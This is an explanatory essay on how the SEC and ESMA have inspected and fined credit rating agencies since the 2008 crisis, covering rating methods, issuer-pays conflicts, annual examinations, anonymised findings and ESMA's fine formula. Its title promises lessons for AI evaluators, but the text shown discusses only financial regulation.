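# SEC and ESMA inspection of credit rating agencies since 2008, and what it implies for AI evaluators

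## Why credit rating agencies came under government inspection

A credit rating agency publishes opinions on how likely a borrower, or a particular security, is to default. Companies, banks, cities and national governments borrow by selling bonds, and a rating gives prospective buyers the agency's view of the risk. Most agencies earn their money from the borrowers they rate. For most of the industry's history, until around the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, no public body routinely inspected them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, now examines every registered agency at least once a year. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises agencies directly and can fine them.

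The credit rating business began in 1909, when John Moody rated US railroad bonds. Poor's Publishing issued its first ratings in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). Moody's, S&P and Fitch now hold more than 95% of the market, according to *Credit Ratings* (2021), an Oxford encyclopedia article.

### What a rating is and how an agency makes one

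Ratings usually run in letters from AAA, the safest, down to D, for debt already in default. The most important division is between investment grade, which is BBB- or higher, and speculative grade, or "junk", which is BB+ or lower. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, a bulletin for investors, describes a rating as a relative ranking of credit risk. A rating does not guarantee repayment or measure whether the bond is fairly priced or easy to resell.

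The letters mean slightly different things at different firms. S&P forecasts the probability of default, while Moody's forecasts expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that lenders would lose. If a bond has a 2% chance of default and its holders would lose 40% of what they lent, its expected loss is 0.8%.

Each agency publishes its methodology, the procedure for turning information about a borrower into a rating. An analyst applies the methodology, often with a statistical model, and recommends a rating to a committee of other analysts and managers, who vote on it. Both the analyst and the committee use judgement. Jay Siegel, a former team managing director at Moody's, told investigators that ratings are "subjective opinions that reflect the majority view of the committee's members".

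After publishing a rating, the agency continues to monitor it, which the industry calls surveillance. According to *Richard Hunter explains ... Ratings*, a primer on the trade site Risk.net, analysts reopen a rating when something happens to the borrower and formally review it at least once a year. For mortgage securities, Moody's and S&P also ran automated tools that flagged weak performers each month. Both firms had few surveillance analysts for the number of securities they rated. In 2007, Moody's had 15 for residential mortgage securities and S&P had about 20, while each firm had rated roughly 10,000 new ones over 2006 and 2007.

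### One mortgage security, from the loans to the AAA

The problems arose in structured finance, where securities are backed by pools of loans and divided into slices of different risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, traced one example in *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of its final report. New Century, a lender to people with weak credit, sold a pool of mortgages to Citigroup, which turned them into a security called CMLTI 2006-NC2.

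Citigroup divided the deal into ranked slices, or tranches. Losses from homeowners who stop paying reduce the lowest slice first and reach the next one only when that slice is gone. Four senior slices, together worth $737 million, were rated AAA and made up 78% of the deal. Eleven middle slices, rated from AA+ down to BB, made up about 21%. The lowest slice, about 1% of the deal, was unrated, and Citigroup shared it with another firm.

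The agencies therefore had to decide how thick a cushion the senior slices needed beneath them to deserve AAA. A thinner cushion leaves more AAA debt to sell, and issuers pay less interest on AAA debt. Buyers of the senior slices accepted between 0.04 and 0.24 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The BBB- slice paid 1.50 points above it, and the BB+ slice, one step lower, paid 2.50. Rating the $13.7 million BB+ slice one step higher would have saved about $137,000 a year in interest.

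Moody's and S&P each earned a fee for rating the deal. Moody's simulated losses in the pool with its model, and the estimate determined how large the junior slices had to be. The lead analyst noted that the deal resembled an earlier Citigroup security built from New Century loans and recommended the same cushion. Moody's then adjusted for some riskier loan types, such as interest-only mortgages. It relied on the issuer's data in such deals and did not sample or review individual loans. Its standard simulations put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in house prices.

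The fee could have influenced a rating at several points. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a staff report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the usual process. The arranger, normally an investment bank, proposed a structure, and the agency commented and suggested changes before running the model. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over how particular features would affect the ratings of individual slices. Managers sat alongside analysts on the committee that voted on the rating. The agency then sent the result to the arranger, who could appeal, and published the rating if the issuer accepted it.

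None of these steps proves that anyone distorted a rating. An agency might reuse the cushion from an earlier deal because of pressure from a good customer, out of habit, or because it fairly judged the two pools to be similar. An outsider who sees only the final AAA cannot tell which, and this is a large part of the case for letting inspectors read the file.

### Who pays for a rating, and who needs one

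Until the crash of 1929, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The crash discredited the agencies, and their business stagnated for decades. In 1970 they moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the borrower whose debt is rated pays for the rating. This creates a conflict of interest, because an agency may rate generously to keep a client or win a new one. Returning to subscriptions would not remove all conflicts, since investors may also want a rating to be high or low to protect their own positions.

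Banks that arrange bond sales have the strongest incentive to seek high ratings, because somebody else owns the bonds by the time a downgrade comes. According to Hunter's primer, the bookrunner (the bank managing the sale) wants "absolutely the highest possible rating" at the outset and worries less about later downgrades.

Competition between rating agencies lets issuers seek several opinions and pay for the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping. S&P staff could see it happening. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published emails as hearing exhibits in April 2010. One from May 2006, about changes to the criteria in S&P's mortgage model, contains a warning that S&P's ratings could come out five notches (steps on the scale) behind Moody's, which would "kill your resi biz". Another, from June 2006, contains a prediction that issuers will be less likely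 to ask S&P to rate secured corporate loans because Moody's will rate them higher.

Ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even when every analyst is honest. Suppose two agencies each make random errors that are as often too high as too low, and the issuer always hires the one that gives the higher rating. Published ratings will then be too high on average. The emails suggest something worse, that staff considered lost business when they discussed criteria. A change in criteria affects every later deal, so pressure on criteria matters more than a favour on one slice of a deal.

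In an opening statement that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee released that same month, Senator Carl Levin said the combined revenue of the three largest agencies had risen from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from complex securities.

Regulators helped create the demand for ratings. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), a label it then applied only to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Later rules allowed money market funds to buy only highly rated short-term debt and placed similar limits on pension funds. Before the crisis, US banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against a AAA one, and ten times as much against a BB one, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Banks and funds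 therefore had reason to want the ratings whether or not they trusted the analysis. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's managing director, told the commission that the agencies "were given a blank check".

### What failed in 2007 and 2008

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to the FCIC's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. A CDO pools slices of other securities and divides the pool into new slices. CDOs bought most of the middle slices of CMLTI 2006-NC2. When Moody's and S&P rated a CDO, they used the existing ratings of the slices it held as model inputs and did not re-examine the underlying mortgages. Any error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's ratings, and part of a pool of BBB slices could be rated AAA.

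Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs or put them on watch for a downgrade. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that by 2010 the two agencies had cut many of their AAA ratings to junk. Moody's downgraded three slices of the Citigroup deal less than a year after it was issued, and every slice eventually lost its original rating.

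The Senate staff wrote that the mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". This claim concerns timing more than underlying cause. The losses were already in the loans, and the agencies recognized them late, when accurate ratings in 2006 would have left far less to correct. The downgrades set off sales because, under the rules described above, many institutions could no longer hold a security once it fell below investment grade.

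### The laws

Before 2006, little kept rating agencies from following their own incentives. The SEC decided which firms counted as NRSROs but had no clear statutory authority over them, and no government agency examined them routinely. Investors who sued generally lost because the agencies persuaded courts that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. That left reputation, which the agencies have long argued is enough to keep them honest.

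In 2006, a year before the crisis, Congress passed an act that let the SEC register and examine credit rating agencies. The SEC used this authority to examine the largest firms for the first time and published the results in 2008. The crisis then led to several further measures in the United States and Europe.

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act | Defined NRSROs in law and gave the SEC power to register and examine them |
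| September 2009 | EU Regulation 1060/2009 | Required agencies to disclose their models and past performance and to publish yearly transparency reports |
| July 2010 | US Dodd-Frank Act | Increased agencies' liability, eased SEC sanctions and ordered a dedicated SEC office |
| July 2011 | Transfer of EU supervision | Made ESMA the direct supervisor of agencies operating in the EU |
| June 2012 | Opening of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) | Put examinations, monitoring and rule-making advice under one roof |
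| May 2013 | EU amendments | Added civil liability and further transparency duties |

The change was more abrupt in Europe. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) points out that European agencies had largely regulated themselves until then. In the United States, the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methodologies behind them, and this limit has shaped its inspections since. The SEC cannot, for instance, tell an agency what to include in its criteria. Its examiners can check whether an agency follows its own policies and methodologies and whether it manages its conflicts of interest, as Kane, then director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR), explained in a 2020 speech, *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*.

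Lawmakers also chose to keep the issuer-pays model, and inspection became the main remedy for the conflict of interest it creates. Dodd-Frank required a study of other ways to pay agencies, and in December 2012 SEC staff recommended a roundtable, which took place in May 2013. Seven years later, according to Kane, an advisory subcommittee was still considering alternatives.

### Independence and accuracy

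According to Kane, the Senate report on Dodd-Frank blamed the bad ratings on conflicts of interest and on too much trust in mathematical models built on inadequate data. The first is a failure of independence, that is, of keeping rating decisions free from the interests of clients, owners, sales staff and analysts. The second is a failure of accuracy, which could have happened even at an agency that nobody paid. OCR's mission lists independence and accuracy as separate aims.

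An independent rater can still be wrong. Siegel told the FCIC that Moody's position at the time was that there was no national housing bubble. An analyst who sincerely believed that, and never thought about the fee, would still have made the cushions against losses too thin. A biased rating can also turn out right by luck. If an analyst raises a shaky company from BB+ to BBB- to keep its business, and the company then survives because the economy is strong, the investment-grade rating will look sound in the record.

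The accuracy of ratings is hard to measure. One default proves little, because some highly rated debt will default even if the ratings are good, so a fair test needs many ratings and several years. The results can also arrive too late to help. By S&P's own figures, only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first rated AAA had defaulted by mid-September 2007, two months after the mass downgrades began. The SEC tells investors that there is no standard or agreed method for measuring the accuracy of ratings.

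Independence is even harder to observe because it concerns the reasons behind a decision. Evidence of it comes from emails, committee records and pay arrangements, or from comparing ratings that clients paid for with ratings they didn't. An examiner who confirms that an agency followed its methodology and managed its conflicts of interest learns something about its independence, but almost nothing about whether the rating was right.

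Most statistical work measures accuracy but not independence. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, count false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings on debt that does not default within a year. Jones and colleagues examine how well ratings distinguish risky banks from safe ones and how much markets react to them. Very little of the later evidence measures both accuracy and independence, and a change in one can be mistaken for a change in the other. If ratings fall after a reform, analysts may have stopped pleasing clients, or they may be marking borrowers down to protect their employer from a fine. In the second case, the agency's own interest still determines the rating, but now lowers it instead of raising it.

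## How the SEC examines rating agencies each year

Examiners from OCR, the SEC's credit ratings office, can read material that outsiders cannot, including committee records, model outputs and records of employees' share trades. The 2024 annual examinations ran from late 2023 to late September 2024 and mostly covered the agencies' activities in 2023.

The SEC's examination covered ten agencies, which its staff sort by revenue into large, medium and small. Fitch, Moody's and S&P are large. A.M. Best, DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) are medium, and Demotech, Egan-Jones, HR Ratings de México and Japan Credit Rating Agency are small. S&P had more than a million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 and Demotech had 432, yet the SEC examines both in the same eight areas every year.

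### Choosing what to look at

SEC staff cannot review a million ratings one by one, so they begin by assessing the risks at each agency. They consider its business, its filings, the findings from earlier years, any weaknesses it has reported itself, and tips and complaints the SEC has received. They also consider how much damage a failure of the agency's controls would do.

SEC staff gather information for its annual examinations throughout the year by talking to the agencies, reading the trade press and academic papers, and meeting foreign regulators. Each of the three large agencies has a "supervisory college", a group in which its regulators from different countries discuss their examinations. The SEC chairs the college for S&P, ESMA chairs the one for Fitch, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority chairs the one for Moody's.

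For 2024, SEC staff picked out four risks: how agencies develop and validate their models, surveillance of outstanding ratings, employees' shareholdings, and ratings of commercial property debt. The staff included surveillance because some agencies periodically send every outstanding rating back to a committee, while others do a lighter review and send only the doubtful ones.

Concerns about a market can shape what SEC examiners review, as happened with commercial property. Lenders had made many property loans in 2013 and 2014, when conditions were easier, and sold them into commercial mortgage-backed securities. Some of those loans were about to fall due, when interest rates were higher and offices emptier. Agencies told SEC staff that they had tightened their assumptions and downgraded some securities. The examiners checked whether analysts at certain agencies had followed the methodology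 and kept the ratings under surveillance, but did not forecast defaults themselves.

Examiners then choose a sample of rating files at each agency. They consider how large each type of debt is in the market and in the agency's business, how actively the agency rates it, and how likely investors are to be harmed if the agency departed from its methodology. They may also choose files from outside the review year in response to a tip.

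It is sensible for examiners to look for problems where they expect trouble, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to how common those problems are. The share of faulty files in the sample will probably be higher than the share among all the agency's ratings. The number of findings can also change from one year to the next because the examiners looked somewhere else.

The examiners also rely on the agency to supply its records. SEC rules require agencies to hand over complete copies, but in 2024 one small agency produced a specially written summary instead of the model outputs it had kept. The staff noticed the substitution and recorded a finding.

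### The eight areas

Whatever the risk assessment turns up, the statute requires every examination to cover eight areas:

- whether the agency follows its own policies, procedures and rating methodologies
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- how it carries out its ethics policies
- its internal supervisory controls, the checks that should catch mistakes and breaches
- its governance, including the work of its board
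- the activities of its compliance officer
- how it processes complaints
- its policies on what former employees do after they leave

The last area matters because an analyst who hopes to work for a client has a reason to give it a high rating. Examiners also check compliance with the SEC's rules for NRSROs. One rule requires an agency to keep a record of its reasons when it gives an asset-backed security a rating materially different from the one its main model implies. Another requires it to publish 14 items of information with each rating action, including the version of the methodology it used and how sensitive the rating is to its assumptions.

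Only some of the examination bears directly on whether clients influence ratings, and the review of conflicts of interest is the most relevant part. Checking that analysts followed the methodology helps indirectly, because an analyst who wants to please a client may have to depart from it, and the file should show the departure. But methodologies leave room for judgement, and an analyst may be able to use that judgement in a client's favour without leaving evidence in the file.

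In 2020 Kane wanted Congress to loosen the list so that her staff could spend more time on riskier areas. Examiners had to review complaints handling and ethics policies at every agency each year, though these areas had produced very few findings since 2011. OCR can run extra examinations aimed at a particular risk, but only in addition to the annual ones. The fixed list does ensure that examiners review every agency's conflicts of interest each year, and it keeps future SEC leaders from quietly dropping the subject.

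### From a finding to the public report

Examiners sometimes discuss possible findings with the agency during the examination. Once all the findings are final, the staff send them to the agency in an examination summary letter, which also recommends remedies.

The staff classify any apparent breach of the securities laws or the SEC's rules for NRSROs as an essential finding, except for minor clerical errors that do not recur. An essential finding becomes a material regulatory deficiency if the conduct could undermine the quality of a rating, impair the objectivity of the rating process, or conflict with the anti-fraud laws.

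Two cases from 2024 illustrate the difference between an essential finding and a material regulatory deficiency. Directors at one large agency used personal email accounts for its business, and SEC staff recorded an essential finding. At another, an analyst voted on a company's rating while owning its securities, and the staff classed that as a material regulatory deficiency.

SEC staff classify breaches by how close they come to the rating decision, which can understate other kinds of harm. When one large agency left a significant number of ratings out of its published history for several years, the staff did not class the omission as a material regulatory deficiency. The omission changed no rating, but researchers need complete histories to measure accuracy.

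The label also determines how much the public learns, because the law requires the SEC to publish agencies' responses only to material regulatory deficiencies. For other essential findings, readers see the breach and the recommended remedy but not the agency's response. Both labels record the opinion of SEC staff, not a ruling by the commissioners or a judge.

Each agency replies in writing with a plan to fix the problems. SEC staff discuss the plan with the agency by phone, request documents if needed, and check progress at the next examination. They consider how quickly the agency acted, how serious the conduct was, and whether they expect the remedy to fully solve the problem. Staff may revisit a remedy they accepted in an earlier year, for example if it turns out not to work.

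By the end of the 2024 cycle, SEC staff had accepted the agencies' responses to most earlier recommendations. The oldest recommendation still open dated from 2022, when the staff found that a small agency did not appear to gather and analyse all the important facts before rating. They told the agency in their 2023 letter that its remedy fell short, but it had done nothing further by the end of the 2024 examination.

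That case shows how far a recommendation alone can go. OCR can repeat it the following year, and it can refer a finding to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates possible breaches and can recommend that the SEC bring a case. The possibility of a referral creates much of the pressure on an agency to comply.

The SEC published its report on the 2024 cycle in January 2025. By then, anything an agency had done in 2023 was one to two years old.

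### Findings without names

The report identifies the agencies it criticizes by labels such as "Large NRSRO #1" and "Small NRSRO #2" instead of by name. The staff assign the numbers at random within each group, so a reader cannot use them to follow one agency from year to year. The statute requires a public summary of the essential findings "as deemed appropriate by the Commission", which leaves the SEC considerable freedom over how to present them.

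The best argument for anonymity is that it encourages agencies to be candid. Kane described an "open and constructive dialogue" with the agencies that revealed problems early, and said they had begun to disclose more of their own breaches. Two of the three material regulatory deficiencies in the 2024 report involved breaches that the agencies had reported to the staff themselves. If the SEC published names, an agency that reported its own breach would suffer publicly, while a rival that concealed one might not.

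Naming an agency may also be unfair, because agencies sometimes dispute the staff's conclusions. In 2024 one small agency denied that a senior employee with a sales role had tried to influence ratings. Publishing its name would have damaged its reputation before anyone had tested the allegation.

It is unclear how much the anonymous labels in the SEC's reports encourage agencies to disclose their own breaches. Agencies that expect examiners every year already have a reason to disclose them, since the examiners may find them anyway. Self-reporting might have grown just as much if the reports had named the agencies, and there is no period of named reports for comparison.

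The harm to users is clearer. The SEC tells them to judge the quality and reliability of an agency's ratings for themselves, but withholds information that would help them do so. In 2024 the examiners recorded findings at all three large agencies, two of the three medium ones and three of the four small ones. An investor who relies on Moody's could work out that examiners had found a problem there, but not whether it was a gap in the paperwork or an analyst voting on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The two agencies with no findings are also worse off, because the report did not name them.

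The SEC has been more open when an agency makes a request. Egan-Jones, one of the four small agencies, applied to extend its registration to government debt and asset-backed securities, which the SEC had barred it from rating as an NRSRO more than a decade earlier. In March 2026 the SEC publicly questioned whether the firm had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC based its doubts partly on nonpublic information. In August it declined the application, Egan-Jones (2026) announced in a press release, adding that the firm expected to be able to address any concerns.

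Egan-Jones was already registered to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions, and investors were using those ratings. The investors learned of the SEC's doubts because the firm had applied to expand. Readers of the 2024 report could not tell which of the findings about small agencies, if any, concerned Egan-Jones.

The SEC has good reason to keep an agency anonymous when it reports a breach and promptly fixes it, since a public penalty would discourage agencies from reporting the next one. The case for anonymity is much weaker when an agency has known about a defect for two years and not fixed it, because the agency is no longer being candid in a way that publicity could discourage. The SEC could name agencies only in cases of the second kind and keep most of the benefit of anonymity, though agencies might then fight harder over the original findings.

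### Following a method and having a good one

Section 15E(c)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bars the SEC from regulating ratings and methodologies, so its Office of Credit Ratings does not assess the quality of an agency's methodologies, models or ratings.

An examiner with today's powers who reviewed the file on CMLTI 2006-NC2, a Citigroup mortgage security, could have checked whether Moody's ran its model as its methodology required, whether the committee recorded its reasons for any large departure from the result, and whether any salesperson took part in the decision. The examiner could also have asked whether fear of losing business had shaped the criteria, since that is a conflict of interest. But the model put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, and the examiner could not have made Moody's change that, so the file would have passed if the analysts had followed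 the methodology.

SEC examiners can check whether an agency tested its model and object if it ignored its own testing procedure, but they cannot tell it to use a better model. In 2024 they looked at how agencies assess whether their methodologies still suit changing conditions, and whether agencies validate their models as their own procedures require. SEC rules also require an agency to publish a notice promptly if it finds a significant methodology error that may change current ratings.

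There are decent reasons to bar the SEC from approving methodologies. If it did approve them, investors might treat a rating as a government guarantee. The SEC already has to warn them that registration is not a "seal of approval". Agencies would also tend to adopt an approved method. They would then all make the same mistake at once, and investors could no longer compare independent opinions. That would defeat one purpose of the 2006 law, which was to give investors more choice through competition.

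Another reason is that the agencies rate governments, including the United States. Government securities account for about 77% of all outstanding NRSRO ratings. Officials with power over methodologies could use it to protect their own government's rating, and the threat to the agencies' independence would then be political instead of commercial.

These reasons are stronger objections to letting the SEC prescribe methodologies than to letting it measure results. The SEC could in principle publish comparisons of how different agencies' ratings had performed without telling any agency how to rate. Agencies already have to disclose their default rates, and Kane said in 2020 that OCR was considering whether performance scorecards would make ratings easier to judge.

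The main objection to barring the SEC from judging ratings is that it can leave nobody checking whether they are reasonable. US insurers must hold capital against their investments, and the amount often depends on an NRSRO's rating. For this purpose, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators set common standards, accepted any SEC-registered agency. In November 2024 the NAIC acknowledged that this could amount to "blind reliance", because the SEC does not judge the ratings either.

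The SEC says users must assess ratings for themselves. This works badly when the user benefits from a high rating. An insurer that holds a highly rated bond needs less capital, so it has little reason to question the rating. Many insurers now use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or to selected investors, so other analysts cannot criticize them. Small and medium agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, according to NAIC figures that the SEC staff cite.

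The NAIC has started to fill the gap. In August 2024 it adopted a procedure for deciding whether a rating is a reasonable assessment of an investment's risk. If it is not, the association's analysts can substitute their own assessment. The NAIC also asked for proposals for a programme to vet the agencies whose ratings it uses. An organization that relies on ratings can thus judge whether they are reasonable, which the SEC cannot do, without dictating a methodology to anyone.

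Checking agencies against their own published methodologies may also reward vagueness. In 2024 examiners faulted a medium-sized agency because its analysts had adjusted a number beyond the range in its published methodology without recording a reason. The published range made the problem easy to spot. An agency that promises only to use "appropriate" adjustments gives examiners much less to test, even though its analysts have more freedom to favour a client.

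### Checking the examiners

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires the SEC to report to Congress every year on its internal supervisory controls, the steps supervisors take to make sure that staff do examinations competently and consistently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews this process at least every three years. It published its latest review, *Securities and Exchange Commission*, in March 2026.

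OCR had 15 such controls in fiscal year 2024. SEC evaluators tested all of them and found every one effective. GAO reviewed how the SEC had carried out the tests, without repeating them, and concluded that the process generally followed the SEC's own framework, which met federal standards.

OCR's perfect score is less impressive given that all 58 controls the SEC tested that year, across OCR and three larger divisions, passed. One control in the Division of Enforcement generally required a plan for each ongoing investigation. The evaluator found that 41 of 45 investigations had no plan in the case system, but accepted other notes instead and passed the control. GAO criticized Enforcement for lacking clear standards in 11 of its 25 tests, but did not make this criticism of OCR. Even a sound test of OCR's controls shows only that supervisors oversee the work as they should, and well-supervised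 examiners can still pick the wrong files.

GAO did find gaps in OCR's written plan for assessing its staff procedures, the instructions that examiners follow. The plan did not explain how the office would:

- identify the objective of those procedures
- identify, monitor and evaluate data on its own work
- document the assessment
- prepare a memorandum on the results for the director

In practice, OCR's 2024 assessment was generally consistent with SEC guidance. The people responsible had done it for years and knew the steps without a complete plan, but GAO worried about what would happen when they left. OCR had also not evaluated its system for developing and revising procedures, which the SEC's internal working group had recommended only in September 2024. The SEC agreed to correct both problems.

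The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) had 43 employees in October 2024 and lost ten of them, or 23%, over the next year, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Five took early retirement or a separation payment, two accepted the government's deferred resignation offer and three left for other reasons. The SEC as a whole lost 18% of its staff. Because the SEC had frozen most hiring, OCR probably had about 33 people at the end of September 2025, or roughly three for each rating agency. Some of them work on rules and market monitoring instead of examinations.

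The office kept its formal role as its staff shrank. In March 2026 GAO still listed OCR as one of nine divisions and offices critical to the SEC's mission, with the same duties of examining rating agencies, administering the rules and giving guidance. But the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, a list of the office's publications, dates the 2025 staff report to April 2026, whereas the previous four came out in January or February. The loss of staff may have caused the delay, but the dates alone don't prove it.

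## How ESMA supervises and fines rating agencies

ESMA has supervised rating agencies in the EU since July 2011. Unlike the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, it has no fixed list of areas to examine at every agency every year, so it chooses what to examine. When it finds a breach, it can also impose a fine itself, without referring the case to a separate enforcement division, and it publishes the agency's name.

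### Registration, fees and routine supervision

An agency established in the EU must register with ESMA before it issues ratings to the public or to subscribers. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) generally allows banks, insurers and investment funds to use a rating for regulatory purposes, such as calculating how much capital they need, only if it comes from a registered agency. A registered agency may also endorse ratings from an affiliate outside the EU if it can show that the affiliate follows equally strict rules. The regulation does not cover private ratings that go only to the client who ordered them, so some of the private ratings that now worry American insurance regulators would fall outside ESMA's authority.

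ESMA has 20 working days to check that an application is complete, then 45 or sometimes 60 to decide whether the agency complies. Applications take much longer in practice, because each request for missing documents starts a new 20-day check. *EU supervision of credit rating agencies* (2015), the European Court of Auditors' audit of ESMA's early work, found that ESMA took 227 calendar days on average over its first ten applications, compared with 373 for the national regulators that handled registration before. ESMA rejected four of its ten applicants, whereas the national regulators had rejected one of 19. ESMA may have been stricter, but the applicants also differed, since the national regulators had dealt with the established firms, including Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

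The agencies pay for their own supervision through fees, which must cover ESMA's full costs. Each agency's share depends on its turnover. This is a little like the issuer-pays model, since the agencies pay the body that judges them. But an agency in the EU cannot switch to a more lenient supervisor, so ESMA has little to lose by being strict. ESMA also does not profit from its fines, which go into the general EU budget.

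Many of the rules ESMA enforces are directly about independence. Analysts may not take part in fee negotiations, and their pay may not depend on the revenue the agency earns from the companies it rates. Agencies must rotate analysts among clients. At least a third of an agency's board members, and no fewer than two, must be independent, and the independent members' pay may not depend on the agency's business performance.

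ESMA's staff decide what to examine by scoring each agency in 13 risk areas, such as conflicts of interest, the rating process and information technology. They combine the scores into a "dashboard" that compares agencies, report the highest risks to ESMA's Board of Supervisors, and draw up a work programme for the year. News or unusual rating data can prompt extra analyses during the year. This gives ESMA the flexibility that Kane wanted for the SEC's examiners, but it also lets ESMA leave an area unexamined for years.

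Agencies also send ESMA data on every new rating within about a day. ESMA's *Public Notice* (2026) on Moody's German subsidiary explains that these data help ESMA spot suspicious patterns in rating actions. The data cover all of an agency's reported ratings instead of a sample of files.

If ESMA wants more information, it can send a simple request, which the agency may decline, or a formal decision, which it must answer. ESMA can enforce the decision with a daily penalty of 3% of the agency's average daily turnover, for up to six months. Its powers also cover the companies an agency rates and the firms to which the agency outsources work. Investigators can copy records, summon staff and request telephone records. They can also enter an agency's offices without warning and seal rooms or books, with help from the police if the agency resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission,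 the judge may check that the measures are proportionate but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

### How far ESMA may judge a methodology

Article 8 of the regulation requires methodologies to be rigorous, systematic and continuous, and requires agencies to validate them against past experience, partly through back-testing. Back-testing means comparing past ratings with what later happened to the borrowers. A supplementary regulation spells out the four requirements:

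- **Rigorous:** the methodology uses relevant factors and reliable data, and the agency explains how much weight each factor carries.
- **Systematic:** analysts apply the same methodology to every rating in a given class of debt.
- **Continuous:** the agency keeps using the methodology unless it has an objective reason to change it.
- **Validated:** the agency checks how its past ratings performed and how far they depend on its assumptions, and it tests its models on data that it did not use to build them.

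Article 23 bars ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. But Article 22a requires ESMA to verify that agencies carry out back-tests, to analyse the results, and to verify that agencies have a process for using those results in their methodologies.

Unlike the SEC, ESMA must look at how ratings performed as well as whether analysts followed the procedure. Neither regulator can tell an agency what assumptions to make.

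When Moody's rated the Citigroup mortgage security CMLTI 2006-NC2, a supervisor with ESMA's present powers could have asked for its back-tests and for a test of how much the AAA ratings depended on its assumption about house prices. The supervisor could have objected if Moody's had done neither. But a back-test would not have revealed the problem with that assumption if the historical data contained no nationwide fall in prices.

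Checking a methodology is hard to separate from interfering with it. If back-tests show that one type of bond defaults twice as often as its ratings imply, ESMA may ask repeatedly what the agency has done about it. The agency could fairly complain that this amounts to an order to change the methodology. But a duty to analyse back-tests would be pointless if ESMA had to ignore bad results.

In its early years ESMA seems to have made limited use of this power. The European Court of Auditors found that the registration files it examined mainly documented whether methodologies were rigorous, and contained much less on the other three requirements. One file had nothing on the agency's modelling techniques or the weights it gave to different factors. The auditors partly blamed the regulation, which does not define the requirements clearly. ESMA has since enforced at least one of them. In 2020 it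 fined Scope Ratings, a German agency, in a case about failing to apply a methodology systematically.

### From a suspicion to a fine

ESMA separates the staff who find a possible breach from those who investigate it and those who decide the case. If supervisors find "serious indications" of a breach, ESMA appoints an independent investigating officer. The officer works at ESMA but must never have been involved in supervising or registering the rating agency.

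The investigating officer can use all the powers described above and see everything the supervisors gathered. The officer sends the agency a statement of findings, considers the agency's reply, and passes the file to the Board of Supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national securities regulators. The agency can then comment on the Board's provisional findings. The officer takes no part in the Board's deliberations.

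If the Board finds a breach, it must take at least one of five measures. It can:

- withdraw the agency's registration
- temporarily ban it from issuing ratings
- suspend the use of its ratings for regulatory purposes
- order it to end the breach
- issue a public notice

The Board must also impose a fine if the agency acted negligently or intentionally. It publishes its decision on any of the five measures within ten working days.

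An agency can appeal a decision to the Joint Board of Appeal, which ESMA shares with the EU's banking and insurance authorities. An appeal does not suspend the decision unless the Board orders it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can also review a fine, and may cancel, reduce or increase it. According to ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* page, the Board sent back decisions in 2019 against four Nordic banks for issuing ratings without authorisation, after which ESMA issued amended decisions without fines, and the Board dismissed Scope's appeal in 2020.

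Unlike the SEC, ESMA names the agency and, since 2018, has published detailed versions of its decisions, but only for cases that reach its Board. Professional secrecy covers most of what its supervisors find and settle with an agency before then.

### The formula for fines

ESMA must calculate fines by a formula in the regulation, starting with a basic amount that depends on the type of breach and the agency's turnover. The basic amount is between €500,000 and €750,000 for the most serious breaches, and between €25,000 and €75,000 for some reporting breaches. It is at the lower end of the range for agencies with turnover below €10 million, in the middle for those between €10 million and €50 million, and at the higher end for those above €50 million.

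ESMA then adjusts the basic amount with multipliers from Annex IV of the regulation:

| Circumstance | Multiplier | Change, as a share of the basic amount |
|---|---|---|
| Each repetition of the breach | 1.1 | +10% |
| Breach lasted more than six months | 1.5 | +50% |
| Breach revealed systemic weaknesses | 2.2 | +120% |
| Breach harmed the quality of ratings | 1.5 | +50% |
| Breach was intentional | 2.0 | +100% |
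| Agency took no remedial action after the breach came to light | 1.7 | +70% |
| Senior management did not cooperate | 1.5 | +50% |
| Certain lesser breaches lasting under ten working days | 0.9 | −10% |
| Senior management had taken all necessary preventive measures | 0.7 | −30% |
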